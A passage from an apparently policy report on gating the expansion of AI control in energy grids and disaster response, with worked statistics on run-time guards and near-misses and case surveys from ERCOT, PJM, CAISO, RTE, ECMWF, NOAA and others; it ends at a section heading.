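The operator can still rely on the first domain's record where the two domains are alike. If a second substation uses the same model of battery, meter and guard, the first year's record is good evidence that the guard receives readings on time and that the fallback takes over. It is much weaker evidence of how the AI system will respond to a different pattern of demand, so the operator can concentrate new tests on that.

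Widening one condition at a time limits what is new at each step, but it is slow, since six conditions at 200 days each would take more than three years. It can also miss failures caused by combinations of conditions. For example, a system may work in heat and under high demand but fail when both occur together. Littlewood and Strigini consider stepwise improvement convincing only where engineers understand how the parts interact.

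Near-misses provide evidence sooner because they are more common than failures. Suppose the AI system proposes an unsafe action 29 times in 200 days and the guard stops every one. The 95% upper limit for that count is about 40, or one unsafe proposal every five days. Engineers then send the guard 300 deliberately unsafe commands, and it stops them all. By the rule of three, it misses at most one in 100. The rate at which unsafe commands reach the battery is therefore at most:

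0.2 a day × 0.01 = 0.002 a day

This rate is one in 500 days, and showing it directly would take 1,500 clean days. The combined confidence is at least 90% rather than 95% because either of the two limits could be wrong.

The shortcut works only if the 300 commands resemble the mistakes the AI system makes. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can judge a monitor's effectiveness apart from the system it monitors, so a new domain or model may require new tests. The record of near-misses must also be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that logs that count failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them conservatively. A guard's log should therefore distinguish needless interventions from missed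 dangers, which are very different failures. A safe outcome after an intervention doesn't show that the intervention was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

These replies answer the objection fairly well for the guard and other equipment around the AI system, but less well for the system's own decisions. A battery's guard can justify moving it to a harder domain, but a regional dispatcher has no simple safe state for a guard to fall back on, so years of success with batteries would do little to justify giving AI that job.

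### A sample gate

The hypothetical gate below is for expanding from one battery to three. The first battery already runs under automatic control within the operating domain set out earlier.

| Item | Condition |
|---|---|
| Step | The original battery and two more of the same model, at separate substations, for 200 days; no other limit changes |
| Earlier evidence | Proofs and hardware tests that lead an independent assessor to put the chance that the guard and its limits are sound at 90% or more |
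| Safe operation | 200 consecutive days on one software version with no limit broken, including at least 30 days below 5°C and 30 above 25°C |
| Guard | 300 deliberately unsafe commands, all stopped; no more than 29 interventions during the 200 days |
| Fallback | 60 test switches to the fixed timetable, all completed within one minute |
| Log | For every decision: software version, weather, demand, state of the meters, the guard's response and whether an intervention was necessary |
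| Signatures | The control-room manager, a protection engineer from outside the project, and the independent assessor |
| Return to human-approved control | 12 or more guard interventions at one battery within 30 days |
| Return to shadow mode | Any software update, or any replaced or recalibrated meter |
| Return to offline tests | Any broken limit at any of the three batteries; the count of clean days restarts at zero |

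The sample operating domain expires after six months, so the operator must renew it once to reach 200 days. The threshold of 12 interventions in 30 days allows for random variation. A battery with 29 interventions in 200 days averages about four a month and would reach 12 by chance in only about 0.2% of 30-day periods.

The last row is strict because a single mishap removes all confidence under Bishop and colleagues' method. They defend this for the early stages, when a system that is as safe as intended should hardly ever fail. The protection engineer and the assessor sign separately because good design and good test results are different kinds of evidence. Britain's nuclear regulator also asks for both, through "production excellence" and independent confidence-building measures that include statistical testing.

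By signing, all three accept up to a 5% chance of a failure during the next 600 battery-days, provided the new sites are comparable with the first. If the first failure ends the trial and costs at most €1 million, the expected loss is no more than €50,000. At the sample battery's trading volume and prices, 600 battery-days without a failure would earn about €720,000.

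## What has happened in energy coordination?

Grid operators use AI mainly to predict what the grid will do and to search documents, and people decide what to do with the results. The best-known experiments with software that operates the grid's switches have used simulated grids. AI comes closest to automatic control on the customers' side, where programs reduce how much electricity buildings and computers use.

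### Forecasts in Texas

ERCOT manages the grid that meets about 90% of Texas's electricity demand. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists the tools its staff already use separately from those it is only considering. Two forecasting tools are in use. One predicts how much energy remains in the grid's batteries, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are customers such as cryptocurrency mines that can cut their consumption at short notice. The battery forecast matters because operators could otherwise count on batteries that will soon run out. For example, a 100 MW battery with 10 MWh left can run at full power for only six minutes.

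Every hour the tools forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week hour by hour. Seven models each make a prediction and the tool averages them. A separate neural network adds another forecast for some extreme weather. How much the averaging helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each model's error has a standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two models have a correlation ρ, the average of n models has an error of:

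σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each model's forecast error has a standard deviation of 100 MWh, averaging seven models would reduce it to 38 MWh if their errors were unrelated, but only to 91 MWh if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. Models trained on the same records usually share errors, so agreement among the seven is weaker evidence than it looks.

ERCOT was also developing a machine-learning tool to find errors in market prices. Most pricing anomalies come from faulty data fed into the program that sets generators' output. Staff use fixed rules to look for anomalies, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT reports that the new tool is faster in early results. This task would suit shadow mode unusually well because investigators can eventually establish whether a price was wrong, regardless of what the software does.

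The other items on ERCOT's list are possibilities, and ERCOT calls its assessment of them preliminary. The one closest to grid control would speed up optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest safe generator settings. This calculation now takes so long that ERCOT has to limit how many cases it studies in real time.

### What PJM tried and dropped

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024), written by PJM staff, describes several projects that worked in tests but went no further.

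| Project | What the tests showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting power exchanged with neighbouring grids | One algorithm forecast some connections exceptionally well | PJM ended it because nobody had the job of maintaining the model |
| Spotting unusual bids in a financial market | The software found outliers | An outlier didn't imply wrongdoing, and staff had no procedure for dealing with one |
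| Spotting unusual local demand | Anomalies appeared as a storm crossed the area | PJM ended it because the anomalies didn't tell staff what to do |
| Finding outage tickets that involve new equipment | One algorithm gave the best balance of false alarms and misses | PJM kept human review because the text needed too much preparation |
| Planning emergency power cuts | Validation succeeded | Operators would still have to verify each plan if PJM adopted the method |

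The forecasting project depended on volunteers with other jobs, and the two anomaly detectors produced information that nobody could act on. Poor accuracy wasn't the main reason for any of the three outcomes, so all three projects would have passed a gate based only on test scores.

The last project in the table is the closest to control. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM ordered the utility American Electric Power to cut off power to some customers before another failure could set off a cascade. PJM's tools were designed to handle one possible failure and one overloaded part of the grid at a time. That day, PJM faced 16 transmission outages, ten possible further failures, and several overloads.

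Planning for overloaded lines jointly can reduce how much power has to be cut. In a simple example, two overloaded lines each need 30 MW of relief. Each megawatt cut in one town takes 0.6 MW off the first line and nothing off the second, and cuts in a second town do the reverse. An operator who deals with the lines one at a time cuts 50 MW in each town, or 100 MW in total. But if each megawatt cut in a third town takes 0.5 MW off both lines, an operator who plans for them together can cut just 60 MW there.

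In PJM's method, conventional optimisation calculates the size of the cut, and a machine-learning algorithm that groups similar items suggests alternative sets of feeders to disconnect. This division is sensible because if the algorithm makes a mistake, the result is a poor list of feeders that an operator can reject. PJM also seems right to insist on a human check, because the plan determines who loses power.

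Walter and colleagues also give a measured example of drift. Between March and May 2020, coronavirus restrictions cut PJM's weekday peak demand by an average of 10.4%. For a model that still predicted 100,000 MW, actual demand would have been about 89,600 MW. PJM knew why demand had changed, but the paper warns that slower changes make it hard to tell when to retrain a model or switch to a backup.

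Other operators were at a similar stage. *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* (2024), from ISON, an international network of grid operators, describes significant work on automated decision support, but this work was research to define the problem. PJM eventually recommended starting with smaller projects. It tested a chatbot that searches its manuals and market rules, and found that it was imperfect but could save staff a lot of time.

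### California's outage requests

CAISO balances electricity supply and demand for about 80% of California. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) announced CAISO's pilot in July 2025 and claimed that AI had "breached the control room doors". The software, OATI's Genie, works on outage requests, which owners of lines or power stations submit to take equipment out of service, usually for maintenance or repair.

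Clerical errors in this work can have physical consequences. If a form gives the wrong date, CAISO might approve work on one line while a neighbouring line is also out, leaving the area unprotected against the next fault. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* explains that staff therefore check each request against other records and run simulations before passing it on.

According to the energy news outlet Latitude Media, Genie divides the task among several agents. One picks out key terms in a request, including its free-text notes, and flags discrepancies. Another finds similar outages in past records. A third compiles nightly summaries for the departments involved. The software can also direct a reviewer to the few relevant operating procedures among hundreds of documents.

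OATI first consulted more than 200 CAISO staff and wrote artificial test cases. By July 2025, operators were testing four agents one by one, with combined tests to follow. Separate tests make it easier to find the source of an error, but they can make the whole system look more reliable than it is. If a request needs all four agents, and each is right 95% of the time with independent errors, the result is fully right only 81% of the time.

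Document search carries a less visible risk. An OATI vice president gave the example of evaluating 200 outage requests, with software picking three important documents for each. If the software left out a necessary document 2% of the time, four of the 200 requests would be reviewed without it. Automation bias makes this kind of omission hard to catch, because the reviewer would see three relevant documents and have little reason to look for a fourth.

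When the pilot began, CAISO had no baseline but planned to measure how long reviews take. OATI hoped to have Genie inside the outage management system by December 2025. OATI's more recent *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes reviewers using Genie within that system, seeing the evidence behind each recommendation and making the final decision. OATI cites results reported by CAISO and puts the workload at more than 500 next-day outage requests.

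That figure shows that the software can handle the volume, but not that it helps. CAISO would need to compare review times and the number of errors reviewers missed before and after it introduced the software. OATI's vice president also told Latitude Media that California would be the first state to "actively manage power outages with AI", although OATI's own description has people managing the outages with advice from the software.

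### Grid switching as a control problem

Switching is much harder to hand over because it changes where power flows. Electricity divides among all available paths according to their impedance, or opposition to the flow, so operators can't simply send it down the line they prefer.

In a simple example, two generators of 450 MW each supply a city through two lines, each with a limit of 500 MW. The second line has twice the impedance of the first, so the first carries 600 MW and the second 300 MW. The first line is overloaded even though the two lines together could carry 1,000 MW. In the substation, both generators and both lines connect to a busbar, a thick conductor that joins them. If the operator splits the busbar and leaves one generator and one line on each half, each line carries 450 MW, which removes the overload without changing generation. But each generator now has only one route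 to the city, so a fault on either line cuts off 450 MW.

Real grids have too many such options to examine them all. A substation with ten connections and two busbars has 2⁹, or 512, possible arrangements, and three such substations together have about 134 million. An action that relieves a line now may also cause an overload when demand rises two hours later.

Researchers usually describe this as a Markov decision process. At each step the software observes the grid's state, takes an action and receives a score, and the next state depends on the current one and the action. A reinforcement-learning program learns in a simulator which actions lead to the highest total score.

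### The competitions

The French grid operator RTE and its partners turned this problem into a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network". *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first. Over six weeks, teams trained programs to run a small simulated grid for several days at a time, in five-minute steps. The score added up the spare capacity on every line. The organisers then ranked the programs on ten scenarios they had kept secret, so teams could not tune their programs to the final test.

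All the leading teams beat the organisers' simple baselines, and reinforcement learning did best. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the 2019 grid had 20 lines, 11 loads and five generators. The 2020 grid had 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators.

| Year | Winning approach | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Double deep Q-learning, with imitation to give it a start | Reinforcement learning outperformed the other approaches |
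| 2020 | Evolution strategies, which vary a program and keep the versions that score best | The grid had about three times as many lines |
| 2021 | Learned modules combined with simulation of each action | An expert system, built on engineers' rules, came second |
| 2022 | An agent modelled on AlphaZero, with a separate optimiser for generators | Brute-force search came second |
| 2023 | An agent trained on a curriculum of tasks, with a conventional optimiser | The task was the same as in 2022 |

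The 2019 winner used a "double" version of Q-learning. Standard Q-learning estimates the future score of each action and picks the highest, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse described earlier in this report. The double version reduces this overestimation by using one estimate to choose the action and another to value it.

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the 2022 winner worked. The program was modelled on AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learns which moves are promising and searches through what might follow. It first tried to fix an overload by switching. If that failed, it tried redispatch, which means changing the output of generators. If neither was enough, it recalculated the redispatch for each of its five best switching actions.

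The runner-up searched for switching actions by brute force and used a conventional optimiser for the generators. Its developers had also tried reinforcement learning but couldn't get better results from it. Learning helped to win the competition, but a search without it took second place. An operator considering a learned controller should therefore compare it with that kind of search as well as with current practice.

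According to *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), most of the top entries intervene only when the grid is in danger, and many simulate an action before taking it. Both practices resemble the run-time guards described earlier.

### Why the winners didn't go straight into control rooms

Size is one obstacle. The 2020 competition grid had 59 lines, while the models that real operators use have more than 10,000 buses, according to Shamseldein. A search that is quick on the competition grid may be far too slow on a model that large.

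The programs were also built to win the competition. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) describes the available approaches as often "partly tweaked for specific competition setups" and calls for much more systematic benchmarking. It places research on this kind of real-time control at "its very beginning". The competition's organisers found the results encouraging, which is compatible with the paper's assessment, because a program can do very well in the competition without anyone knowing how it would perform on another grid.

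The simulation check is also weaker outside a competition. In a competition, the model that tests an action can follow the same equations as the grid that receives it. A real grid may have a stuck breaker or a line with a lower rating than the database gives, so an action that passes the check can still cause an overload.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) presents another controller inspired by AlphaZero. Its researchers thank the research department of EnBW, a German energy company, for support and discussion, which is useful contact with a utility but not a trial in its control room.

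### Agents that run studies

RTE's researchers have tried language-model agents on a task with more time for review. Before approving maintenance or a new line, engineers simulate many possible conditions and look for overloads. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) note that RTE's ten-year plan combines 18 sets of assumptions about production and consumption. If engineers tested 1,000 possible failures under each set, they would have 18,000 results to interpret.

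Picault and Goubet connected agents to RTE's simulation software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other programs. The connection gives an agent 34 tools for tasks such as loading a grid, changing it and testing the loss of each component. In the intended workflow, a planning agent proposes the steps and a person approves the plan. Other agents then carry it out and check with the person again when the study takes a new direction.

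Some of the difficulties have more to do with how the language model connects to the grid software than with its intelligence. Such connections usually treat each request as new, so an agent that had just removed a line from the grid model could get its next result from a grid with the line still in place. The researchers' software avoids this by keeping the altered grid in memory for the whole session. A study can also produce more results than a language model can read at once, so ordinary code filters and summarises them first. That filter should be tested separately, because the agent can't warn anyone about an overload that the filter leaves out. Engineers can still request the full results, and the software can export the study as a script for them to rerun.

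In early tests, an agent completed a study of single failures on standard test grids and on RTE grids of realistic size. That goes beyond Grid-Mind, whose author hadn't compared it with utility-grade studies of large grids. But Picault and Goubet haven't yet measured how often the agent succeeds. They plan to test the tools without an agent first, then test complete studies, and finally assess how useful RTE's staff find the system.

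The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, is developing similar assistants. Slides from EPRI (2026) describe Raphson, which drafts a plan for an engineer's approval, runs batches of simulations and writes up the results. EPRI wants it to handle models with 150,000 buses. Its experiments include finding relays that would operate when they shouldn't. An agent for this work could also update relay settings. This is harmless in a study but would be among the riskiest uses of AI if the new settings went straight to live equipment.

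Another EPRI program, aLLarMa, lets control-room staff ask questions about alarms in plain English. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and claims that this design eliminates hallucinations, but the slides include no test results. Separation could stop the model from inventing a reading, but the model might still misinterpret the question or explain a correct reading badly. The 2026 version has begun to suggest basic actions as well as describe the grid. EPRI should test these suggestions separately, since a tool can retrieve alarms reliably and still recommend the wrong response.

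EPRI has also run a competition in unit commitment, the problem of deciding which power stations to start and when. It used realistic scenarios with data from the Irish power system and was due to close in March 2026. As in RTE's competitions, entrants could compare methods on the same task without risking anyone's electricity supply.

### Turning down demand

Software can also help a grid by changing customers' electricity use. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, RAND, 2024) used PyPSA, an open-source model of the power system, to estimate the effect of several AI applications. RAND later summarised the results for one very cold week in Europe.

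| Application | Effect on reserves | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Load reduction: automatic adjustment of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings | More than doubled | Average cost about 10% lower |
| Load shifting: moving consumption to cheaper hours | Improved, with fewer sharp swings in demand | Little effect on prices |
| Automatic control of wind-farm turbines | No clear benefit reported | Almost no savings |

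A small cut in demand can more than double reserves, because reserves are the small difference between generating capacity and demand, which are both large. If a region can generate 104 GW and demand is 100 GW, it has 4 GW to spare. Cutting demand by 5% raises that to 9 GW.

Shifting 5 GW away from a four-hour peak would leave the same 9 GW to spare during those hours. But that energy must still be generated, and spreading it over the other 20 hours adds 1 GW to each. In a week when expensive power stations run day and night, shifting demand may save little money. This could explain the difference in cost, though RAND's summary doesn't give a reason.

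The figures come from a model of one difficult week in Europe, where the researchers found their best data. If that week made up 4% of a region's annual electricity cost, a 10% saving that week would lower the annual cost by only 0.4%. The model shows how the grid would benefit if buildings reduced their demand, but not whether the software would reliably make them do so.

Van Soest and colleagues are cautious about the poor result for turbines. They found no evidence that AI helps on the grid's side of the customer's meter, but acknowledge that the limits of their method may explain this. They also found that combining applications doesn't necessarily improve every aspect of energy security, so an operator can't estimate the combined benefit by adding up the results of separate pilots. RAND's simulations of mixed adoption also raise doubts about whether the gains last as more operators use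 AI.

A London trial tested demand reduction on real equipment. Electrical Review's *UK-first AI grid trial cuts London data centre power demand* (2026) reports that Emerald AI used its software to control 96 Nvidia processors at a data centre run by Nebius. Over five days in December 2025, the partners sent the site more than 200 simulated requests to use less power. They say the site responded every time and cut demand by up to 40% while its computing work continued as normal. The technology journalist Adshead quotes Emerald AI's chief executive as saying that power fell by more than a third within 30 seconds of a night-time signal.

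This is closer to automatic control than anything in the operators' own projects. The requests were simulated, but the processors did use less power. The task is also a good first domain because the operator can restore the power within moments, and a failed response at one small site wouldn't endanger the grid. If each processor drew 2 kW, including supporting equipment, the group would draw 192 kW. A 40% cut would then free about 77 kW, less than 1% of what the sample battery in this report can deliver.

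The 200 responses weren't really independent, because they came from one site in one week, with the same software throughout. If they had been, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than 1.5%. The partners are also reporting on their own product. A grid operator that wanted to rely on it would need its own meter readings, a record of which computing jobs slowed down, and tests in summer, when cooling needs more power.

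### Does AI already control any grid directly?

RAND reports that grid operators in the United States and elsewhere have started to use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Isolating a fault means opening breakers, so software that did this without approval would be controlling grid equipment automatically. But RAND doesn't name a system or say who gives the final command. Protective relays have long isolated faults by fixed rules, and AI may only be helping staff find the damaged section.

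Claims about whole countries are even harder to interpret. Van Soest and colleagues found AI already deployed in the electricity systems of China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Their summary doesn't separate forecasting from control, so it doesn't establish that AI operates switches in any of them. To establish that, an operator would have to show which equipment the AI controls, which actions it is permitted to take, and what happens when it proposes an action outside its limits.

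### The phase each use has reached

In the uses described here, AI has authority to act automatically only on customers' consumption. The operators' forecasts and document tools inform people, and the switching agents are still being tested offline.

| Use | Phase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's battery and large-load forecasts | Advisory mode | ERCOT's account of tools in use |
| ERCOT's price-error detector | Offline test | Early results reported by ERCOT in 2025 |
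| PJM's method for planning power cuts | Offline test | Successful validation |
| CAISO's outage assistant | Advisory mode, as a pilot | Accounts from CAISO and OATI |
| Switching agents from the competitions | Offline test | Rankings on simulated grids |
| Study agents at RTE and EPRI | Offline test | Early tests and demonstrations |
| Load reduction in buildings | Automatic control in some buildings; limits unclear | RAND's description; its benefits for the grid are modelled |
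| Load reduction at the London data centre | Bounded automatic control, for five days | The partners' own results |

For a switching agent, the next phase would be shadow mode in a real control room. The agent could log what it would have done whenever a line neared its limit, and engineers could use a detailed simulator to compare that with what the operators did. Evidence would build up slowly, because the best agents act only when the grid is in danger. If the grid is in danger 2% of the time, in spells of about an hour, there would be about 175 spells in a year. Even if every proposal in that year passed the simulator, by the rule of three the true rate of bad proposals could still be as high as about one spell in 58.

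## What has happened in disaster response?

In a disaster, software can forecast the hazard, detect it once it has begun, or help decide who gets aid. The case for automation weakens in that order, mainly because mistakes become harder to see. The next day's weather shows whether a forecast was right, and a fire crew can check a report of smoke. But if the software wrongly leaves a family off an aid list, its records may never include that family.

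### AI weather forecasts alongside the old ones

Conventional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate the coming days' weather, while AI models learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the centre began running its AI model, AIFS, four times a day in October 2023 and published the results. It put the model into operation on 25 February 2025, after roughly 2,000 test runs.

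This trial resembled shadow mode, except that anyone could see and use the forecasts. Unlike a shadow run of a controller, it could also show how accurate the model would have been in service, because the weather doesn't depend on the forecast.

At the launch, ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The centre kept running its physics-based model, the IFS, alongside it. In July ECMWF added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes (ECMWF, 2025). In August it released a new version to correct a problem with precipitation forecasts. The version that went live in February had replaced an older one, so some of the trial record came from different software.

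ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5–15% lower than the IFS's for most variables. The centre still considers the IFS indispensable for fine detail, because its grid points are 9 km apart, compared with 31 km for AIFS. AIFS also depends on the older system's estimate of the current atmosphere, which combines about 60 million observations with an earlier short-term forecast. Both models start from this estimate, so the IFS can take over if AIFS fails, but a bad estimate would spoil both forecasts.

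NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, took a similar approach but adapted an existing model. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agency fine-tuned a Google DeepMind model to emulate its own global forecasting system. NOAA planned to monitor its experimental AI systems in real time and compare them with its other models. In December 2025 it put three products into service: a single AI forecast, a 31-member AI ensemble, and a hybrid that combines AI with physics-based forecasts. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that the AI ensemble was about as skilful as the conventional ensemble and needed 9% of the computing resources.

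### Why AI models forecast weak storms

AIFS predicts where a tropical cyclone will go much better than how strong it will be. Part of the reason is that developers often train such models to minimise average squared error, which rewards hedging. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, with winds of 100 knots in the town it hits and 40 knots in the other. A forecast of 70 knots for both towns is certain to be wrong, but its average squared error is 900. A forecast of 100 knots for one town and 40 for the other has the storm's strength right, but its average squared error is 1,800 because it has the wrong town half the time.

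In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) also blame the coarse grid for AIFS's underestimates of cyclone winds, which averaged almost 29 knots in 2025. An error of that size would make a 115-knot Category 4 hurricane look like a Category 2. For storms that strengthened rapidly, the typical error was around 70 knots.

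The researchers trained a second program on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict and correct these errors. On the 2025 storms, it cut the average underestimate to about 2 knots and the error for rapidly strengthening storms to about 23 knots. As of August 2026, ECMWF had not yet built or stress-tested a real-time version.

Training can also improve one part of a forecast while making another worse. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* found that a training method like the one used for the operational AIFS improved storm tracks but left intensity forecasts worse than those of the IFS. Another version kept most of the improvement in tracks and had a much smaller intensity bias. Either version could pass a gate based on one average score, so a weather service that wants to warn people about wind should set a separate condition for intensity.

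### Do AI models miss record heat?

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that AI models are worse than physics-based ones at predicting record heat, cold and wind. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such conclusions depend on the scoring method.

Suppose a town's record high is 40°C. Over ten hot days, one model always forecasts 42°C and another always forecasts 38°C. The temperature reaches 42°C on two days and 38°C on the other eight.

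| Scoring method (lower is better) | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error on the two record days only | 0 | 16 |
| Average threshold-weighted error over all ten days | 9.6 | 0.8 |

The first method leaves out the bold model's eight false alarms. The second counts each false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on weather from 2022. The physics-based model tended to do best when they scored only the record events, and the AI models generally did better when false alarms counted too. Most of the difference came from forecasts being systematically too high or too low, an error that statistical correction can reduce.

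Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the fair comparison is between ensembles. They found that 39–45% of record-hot temperatures over land in 2022 were above every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction brought the IFS figure down to 9–16%, so a weather service that already makes this correction would miss about as few records as WeatherNext 2. The AI ensembles still had better overall scores for extreme heat. The study covers only heat in a single year, so it doesn't address the concerns about wind.

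Emergency managers need reliable probabilities more than consistently bold or cautious forecasts. If opening cooling centres costs €20,000 and would prevent €200,000 of harm in record heat, a city should open them whenever the chance of a record is above 10%. Wessel and colleagues found that records occurred 1.48 times as often as the uncorrected IFS ensemble predicted three days ahead. If that ratio applied evenly, a forecast chance of 8% would correspond to an actual chance of about 12%, and a city relying on the forecast would wrongly keep the centres closed.

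### Two hurricane seasons

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the NHC's official forecasts with the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble. Track error is the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). Intensity error is the difference between its predicted and actual maximum wind speeds, in knots.

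| Ocean and lead time | Track error, NHC | Track error, DeepMind | Intensity error, NHC | Intensity error, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 27.3 | 27.5 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

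DeepMind's three-day track errors were 18% lower than NHC's in the Atlantic and 14% lower in the eastern Pacific. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's in the Atlantic and less accurate in the eastern Pacific. NHC's forecasters could consult AI models when these were available in time, so the comparison doesn't fully separate human forecasting from AI. It also excludes the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's forecasts weren't yet available.

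The five-day Atlantic figures are based on only 59 forecasts, and these aren't independent. NHC issues a forecast every six hours, so a storm that lasts a week can produce 28, many of which may share the same mistake.

NHC published its official verification of the 2025 season in March 2026, and the figures for 2026 are still unofficial. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports calculations by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% lower than NHC's at five days, and the two were about equal on intensity.

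However, the forecasts that are most accurate on average aren't always the easiest to act on. DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, but its predictions shifted from one run to the next. Franklin thought NHC had settled on the right track sooner. Officials can't order an evacuation and cancel it every six hours, so NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency.

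In 2026, NHC gave AI a larger role by adding DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models' predictions (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Forecasters still decide what to publish, so the model is used in advisory mode.

### What rare events leave untested

NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports one Atlantic hurricane in 2026, compared with seven in an average year. The season therefore gave forecasters little new evidence about how well AI predicts Atlantic hurricanes, even though the models ran every day.

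To be 95% confident that a model badly misjudges no more than one major hurricane in ten, NHC would need to test it on about 30 major hurricanes without a bad error, by the rule of three. An average Atlantic season has three, so the test would take about ten years. Weather services replace their models much faster than that. AIFS, for example, went into operation in February 2025, changed in August, and was due for another new version in May 2026.

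Old storms can provide some of the missing test data, but only if the developers kept them out of the training data. Maier-Gerber and colleagues held back all of 2025 for this reason. Ordinary weather provides plenty of data, but it can't replace data on extremes, as AIFS's errors on rapidly strengthening storms show.

### Paying out before a flood

Flood forecasters also often can't check their predictions, because many rivers have no gauge. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing et al., 2024) describes a Google model that learns from rivers with gauges and predicts floods on rivers without them. Nearing and colleagues tested it by hiding some gauges' records during training, then comparing the model's predictions with those records. Its forecasts several days ahead were about as reliable as the same-day estimates of the leading global system. This is good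 evidence that the model works on rivers similar to the hidden ones, but weaker evidence that it works on a remote river unlike any in the data.

Aid organisations, including the charity GiveDirectly, have used Google's forecasts to send people cash before a flood arrives. In such schemes, the organisation decides in advance what forecast will trigger the payments, so that nobody has to debate the decision as the water rises.

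Suppose a district has a serious flood one year in five, and the forecast catches 80% of floods but gives a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Over a century, it would trigger 16 cash payments before floods and eight in years without one. A third of the payments would be false alarms, but poor households could still use the money. False alarms would do much more harm if the forecast triggered evacuations, which cost people income and can make them less willing to leave next time. A forecast may therefore be good enough to release cash automatically but not to order people out of their homes.

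### Spotting fires and earthquakes

In 2023 Cal Fire, California's state fire agency, began testing software that looks for smoke in pictures from ALERTCalifornia, a camera network run by the University of California San Diego. When the software detects possible smoke, staff at a command centre check the picture and decide whether to send a crew. Cal Fire started with a few command centres and extended the system to the others within months. The software spotted some fires before anyone had called 911.

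Early detections are useful, but counting them doesn't show how many fires the software missed. To find that out, Cal Fire would have to compare the alerts with all the fires that people reported. Emergency calls also serve as a fallback, so fires the software misses are reported no later than they were before, as long as people keep calling.

False alarms limit how far the agency can automate its response, because dust, fog and low cloud can look like smoke. If 1,000 cameras each took a picture every minute, the software would examine 1.44 million pictures a day. Even if it wrongly reported smoke in only one of every 100,000, it would raise about 14 false alarms a day. Staff can check that many pictures in minutes, but sending a fire engine to each location would take crews away from real fires.

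Earthquake warnings leave no time for this check. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey runs for the West Coast, uses fixed algorithms rather than a learned model. Its sensors pick up the fast, weak waves that arrive before the strong shaking. Suppose the strong waves travel at 3.5 km per second and the system takes seven seconds to detect an earthquake and send an alert. A city 70 km away then gets 13 seconds of warning, but a town 20 km away is already shaking when the alert goes out.

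The agency released ShakeAlert in stages, first to test users, then to organisations such as railways, and later to the public. Public alerts began in California and then extended to Oregon and Washington. Some organisations let alerts trigger actions without human approval, such as slowing trains. An unnecessary stop delays passengers for a few minutes, whereas a derailment could kill them. ShakeAlert is therefore a precedent for automatic action only when nobody has time to approve it and a false alarm does little harm.

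### Choosing who gets cash

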